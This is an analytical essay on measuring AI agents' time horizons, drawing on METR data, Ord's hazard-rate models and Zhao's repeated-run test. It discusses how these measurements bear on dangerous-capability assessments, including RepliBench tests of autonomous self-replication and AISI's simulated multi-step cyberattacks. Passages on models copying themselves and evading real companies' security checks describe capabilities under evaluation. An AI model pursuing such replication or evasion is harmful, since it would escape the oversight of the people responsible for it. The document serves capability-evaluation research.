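*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported 80% horizons that were 17% to 25% as long as the 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio of 25% close enough to his prediction, given the noise in the data. Claude Opus 4.5 was further from his prediction, with a ratio of about 9%. On METR's original suite, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes.

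Some of that gap may be measurement error. METR (2026) put the lower end of the interval for the 50% horizon at 1 hour 49 minutes. If that were the true value, Ord's formula would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the measured 27 minutes. If the true value were 4 hours 49 minutes, it would predict 93 minutes.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Another explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Suppose that 60% of tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 18 hours, and 40% are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Each task has a constant failure rate, exactly as Ord proposed. The results for the whole mix are very different from those of a single failure rate with the same 50% horizon:

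| Length of task | One failure rate for all tasks | Mix of easy and hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 4 hours 46 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 0.1% | 9% |

The mix has an 80% horizon of 28 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 46 minutes, almost the same as METR's figures for Opus 4.5. The numbers are invented and were chosen to produce this match, so it shows only that the explanation is possible. Hard tasks lower the average success rate on short tasks, and nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

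The bottom row matters most for a dangerous-capability assessment. An assessor who extrapolated from a single half-life would give a 48-hour attack a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. But an attacker who could choose among targets might find one on which the model succeeds far more often.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption that an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task, after a formula that lets the rate change had fitted METR's data with a falling rate for every model. But a mix of tasks with different constant failure rates also produces a curve that appears to have a falling rate, because as tasks get longer, the successes come increasingly from the easy ones. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's type of curve can't distinguish the two explanations if the 80% horizon is at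 most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the agent will succeed on both of two runs of the same task exactly as often as it succeeds once on tasks twice as long. This holds even for a mix of easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. The failure rate is probably falling during the task if two successes are as rare as one success on a task three times as long, and probably rising if they are only as rare as one success on a task 1.5 times as long.

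Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, the results suggested a rising rate. This might happen because mistakes compound, or because a task's difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs for it. In the newer data, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually completed while being timed. All these findings rest on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, such as that separate runs of a task are independent.

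The time estimates may account for part of the spread. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post that reanalysed the results, argued that METR overstated 80% horizons about tenfold by ignoring differences in difficulty. METR researchers disputed this in the comments, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length, which already captures much of the variation. A statistician who works with METR added that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks, and that the times for the rest were rough estimates.

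Differences between kinds of work are larger still. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. If an attack is mostly programming but includes one step that requires visual computer use, an agent could fail at that step nearly every time, and you couldn't predict this from the attack's total length or the agent's time horizon on software tasks.

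### Components of autonomous replication

AISI published RepliBench in April 2025 to detect whether AI systems are gaining the ability to make working copies of themselves without human help. It tests components of that ability separately. Unless an assessor also knows how the components depend on each other, the scores may set only wide limits on the chance that a system completes them all.

Component scores don't show whether the model could move from one part to the next using only what it had produced itself, or whether it would notice and fix an early mistake before it ruined a later part. They also can't show that the list of components is complete. An end-to-end test would address the first two questions directly, but success in a closed simulation would still leave doubt about whether the model could evade real companies' security checks or keep its copies running for months.

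### What a test of the whole leaves out

End-to-end tests take a lot of computing power or participants' time. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attacks. It found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and it expected further gains beyond it, so a failed run may mean only that the token limit was too low. Hong and colleagues' trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time and produced nine completions. The AI companies released new models during the trial, and more before the results came out.

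Few testers can do enough runs to support a "not reached" verdict by end-to-end testing alone. Opus 4.6 failed all ten runs of the 32-step attack, which still leaves a 95% upper limit of 26% on its chance of finishing. It completed 16 steps on average, and an assessor can look at where the runs stopped and test those steps many more times. If the model rarely gets past one of them, the upper limit falls sharply. Step-level tests are most useful when the whole-task runs have all failed. If the model has finished the whole task several times, a low product of step success rates is no reason to doubt that it can.

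Many end-to-end tests also restrict the routes a model can take. According to *AgentCyberRange* (2026), most existing tests of the later stages of a cyberattack use small networks and fixed attack paths. Fixed paths remove much of the advantage of testing the whole task, because a model that can follow only the designers' route cannot find one they missed.

Even tests of a whole task seldom cover everything the real task involves. In AISI's simulations, the attacker already has access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alert carries no penalty. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one workflow. But they also could not ask other people for help or study outside the sessions, which made the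 work harder than it might be for a real attacker.

An assessor has to estimate the effect of whatever the test omits, often by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a model finishes the 32-step attack 60% of the time on an undefended network, and a defender would have an independent 5% chance of stopping it at each step. The model would then succeed about 12% of the time, or about 31% if the defender's chance were 2% per step. The estimate depends heavily on this per-step chance, which the original test did not measure, and on the assumption that the steps are independent.

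Testers can replace some of these estimates with measurements. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments in which AI attackers face the same network with and without AI defenders, to measure the defence's effect on success rates. AISI also plans simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Each addition makes the test more like the real activity, but also more expensive to run. Successes also become rarer, so testers will need more runs to measure the success rate.
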